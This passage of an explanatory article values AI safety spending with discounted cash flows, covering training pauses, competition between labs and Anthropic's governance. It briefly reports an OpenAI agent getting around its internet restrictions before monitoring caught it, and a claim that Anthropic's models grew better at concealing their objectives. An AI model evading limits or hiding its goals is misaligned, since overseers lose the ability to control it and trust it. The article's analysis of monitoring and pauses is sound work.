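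The company's benefit does not change, because its shareholders can't lose more than the whole company. The shareholders and directors would also lose their lives, and any of them may want to pay for the programme for that reason, but a valuation based on profits does not include it.

### How much the rate matters

The effect of the discount rate depends on how soon the catastrophe would happen. The next table uses the $60 trillion loss again, without the multiplier, and varies only the year of the catastrophe.

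| Years until the catastrophe | Value at 9% | Value at 1% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $46 billion | $58 billion | 1.3 |
| 10 | $25 billion | $54 billion | 2.1 |
| 50 | $0.8 billion | $36 billion | 45 |

People who expect dangerous AI within a few years therefore have less reason to argue about discount rates. If the catastrophe is three years away, lowering the rate from 9 to 1 percent raises the programme's value by only about a quarter, from $46 billion to $58 billion. The lower rate still changes the decision in this example, but only because the programme's cost lies between those two values.

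Estimates of how well a programme works can differ by much more. One expert might think $50 billion of safety work would lower the risk by one percentage point, while another expects a hundredth of a point.

| Reduction in the probability | Value to society at 9% | Value to society at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | $2.5 billion | $5.4 billion |
| 0.1 points | $25 billion | $54 billion |
| 1 point | $253 billion | $543 billion |

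The programme fails at both rates in the first row and passes at both in the last. The choice between 9 and 1 percent changes the decision only if the reduction is between about 0.09 and 0.20 points.

Companies can gather some evidence of how well a safety measure works. When an OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access in September 2026, the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff stepped in three minutes after receiving it, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. Repeated tests of this kind could show how often monitoring catches an escape, though not how often an escape would lead to a catastrophe. The evidence could also get worse. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at concealing their objectives and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline.

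The programme's value also depends on how long the catastrophe is assumed to last. If consumption stayed halved for three years instead of one, the programme would be worth $70 billion to society even at 9 percent.

### Safety work that customers pay for

Some safety work earns ordinary revenue. For example, a tool that stops AI agents from leaking data may attract business customers while also making catastrophes less likely. Its sales would probably rise and fall with the economy, as other software sales do, so the WACC is the right rate for discounting the profits.

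Suppose the $50 billion programme also produces tools that earn an expected $7 billion in profit each year for ten years. Discounted at 9 percent, these profits are worth $44.9 billion. Averting the company's own ruin adds $0.9 billion, discounted at the safe rate. The total of $45.8 billion is less than the programme's cost, so the company should turn it down unless it expects profits closer to $8 billion a year.

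If the finance officer discounted everything at 1 percent because the project is called safety work, the profits would appear to be worth $66.3 billion, and the company would approve a project that loses money for its shareholders. Discounting the averted loss at 9 percent would be the opposite mistake, an example of the WACC fallacy. The officer can avoid both mistakes by valuing the profits and the averted loss separately.

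The commercial revenue makes the safety benefit much cheaper for a government to secure. With the expected $7 billion a year in profits, the company is only $4.2 billion short of breaking even. A subsidy slightly above that would make the programme worthwhile for its shareholders, and society would avert a loss worth $54 billion at a 1 percent discount rate.

Safety work can also earn money indirectly, by keeping customers and governments willing to use AI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman said the shift towards safety will have a cost but will be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies. If that confidence brings in future sales, the company should discount those sales at its WACC too.

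A small safety budget can be justified even if it brings in no revenue. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work in 2026, according to 北京商报. If each engineer's time is worth $1 million a year, one year of this work costs $150 million. At a 9 percent discount rate, the work would pay for itself for the $1 trillion company if it lowered the chance of ruin in year ten by about 0.04 percentage points.

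### Training pauses as an investment

Postponing a new model is also a safety investment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. The company reported that tightening security in its research systems had brought "great cost and delays".

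The company paused again in September after the agent got around its internet restrictions. It announced this pause on the 25th and expected to need another as AI develops (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the incident happened and planned to start a new one. That month it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model that the company's head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

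OpenAI went on selling its existing products during the September pause, so the main cost was that future products would arrive later. Suppose a new model's profits are worth $200 billion on the day of its release. Delaying the release by t years reduces their value today by

$200 billion × (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + discount rate)ᵗ).

A two-week delay costs about $0.7 billion at a 9 percent discount rate and $0.1 billion at 1 percent. Suppose the company instead delays the model by three months, and this lowers the probability of the $60 trillion catastrophe in year ten by 0.01 percentage points.

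| Discount rate | Cost of the delay | Company's own averted loss | Society's averted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | $4.3 billion | $0.04 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 1% | $0.5 billion | $0.09 billion | $5.4 billion |

A high discount rate counts against the pause twice, because it raises the cost of delaying profits and lowers the value of the averted loss. The correct calculation discounts the delayed profits at 9 percent, since they carry ordinary business risk, and the averted loss at the safe rate. The pause then costs $4.3 billion and is worth $5.4 billion to society before any risk multiplier. The company loses money on the pause at either rate.

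Competition can make a delay cost the company more than the wait alone would. If the model would earn its $200 billion evenly over two years, until rivals' models replaced it on a fixed date, a two-week delay would lose about $3.8 billion in profits at almost any discount rate. Much of this would be a loss only to the company, because rivals would make some of the sales instead. Society would lose whatever benefits customers had to wait for, such as faster medical research.

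A pause may also leave expensive computers idle. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. A company has to pay its leases whether or not it is training a model, but it can reduce the cost of a pause by using the same computers to serve customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan.

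The discount rate hardly matters for some safety measures. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run it. Much of the benefit comes in the same weeks as the cost, when monitoring stops the model from doing damage, so discounting barely reduces that benefit.

### Pausing alone or together

The benefit of a pause also depends on what rivals do. If faster progress by less careful companies cancelled half the reduction in risk, the three-month pause would be worth $2.7 billion to society and would no longer cover its cost. If rivals paused too, risk could fall further and each company would lose fewer customers.

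According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says that its September pause hurt its competitive position and that a developer holding back alone can fall behind competitors. *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's November statement, proposes shared safety standards as a starting point. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing agreed limits, but the proposal does not specify the first limit.

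Anthropic argued in August that its own safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's October filing with the US stock market regulator as a refusal to slow down alone. He notes that Anthropic accepts outside evaluators working inside the company, but wants the rest of the industry to join any broader slowdown. This position makes financial sense for a company that would bear the whole cost of a delay and receive little of the benefit. It also means that each developer may wait for the others.

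### Who controls the choice

Anthropic's directors do not have to reject a programme just because it loses money for shareholders. Anthropic's October *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company is a public benefit corporation whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. They could therefore count some of the $59 trillion that an ordinary valuation leaves out, though the duty does not specify how much weight to give each interest.

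The filing also shows who chooses the directors:

- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board.
- The seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters.
- Public shareholders have the remaining 49.9 percent between them.
- Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google, mainly hold shares without votes.

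Amazon and Google were set to own over a quarter of the company, according to *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range* (Dina, 2026). Index funds and other public investors could not force the company to adopt or cancel the programme, even if they all agreed.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. The trust would therefore have to influence a training pause through the directors it elects. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he considers it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

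The founders' finances give them mixed incentives. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. Each founder's full stake is a little over 1 percent of the company. If Anthropic spent $50 billion on safety with no commercial return, each founder's shares would lose roughly $0.7 billion in value, or $0.14 billion after the donations. Giving away shares reduces what the founders would personally lose from safety spending, but also what they would lose if the company failed.

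Control could change before a ten-year programme pays off. The founders' special share disappears if fewer than three of them remain, for 90 days, in the company that holds it. The trust would still elect most of the board, but public shareholders would gain much more say over the remaining seats and other votes. If the founders still have the share but can't agree on how to use it, its votes follow those of the public shareholders.
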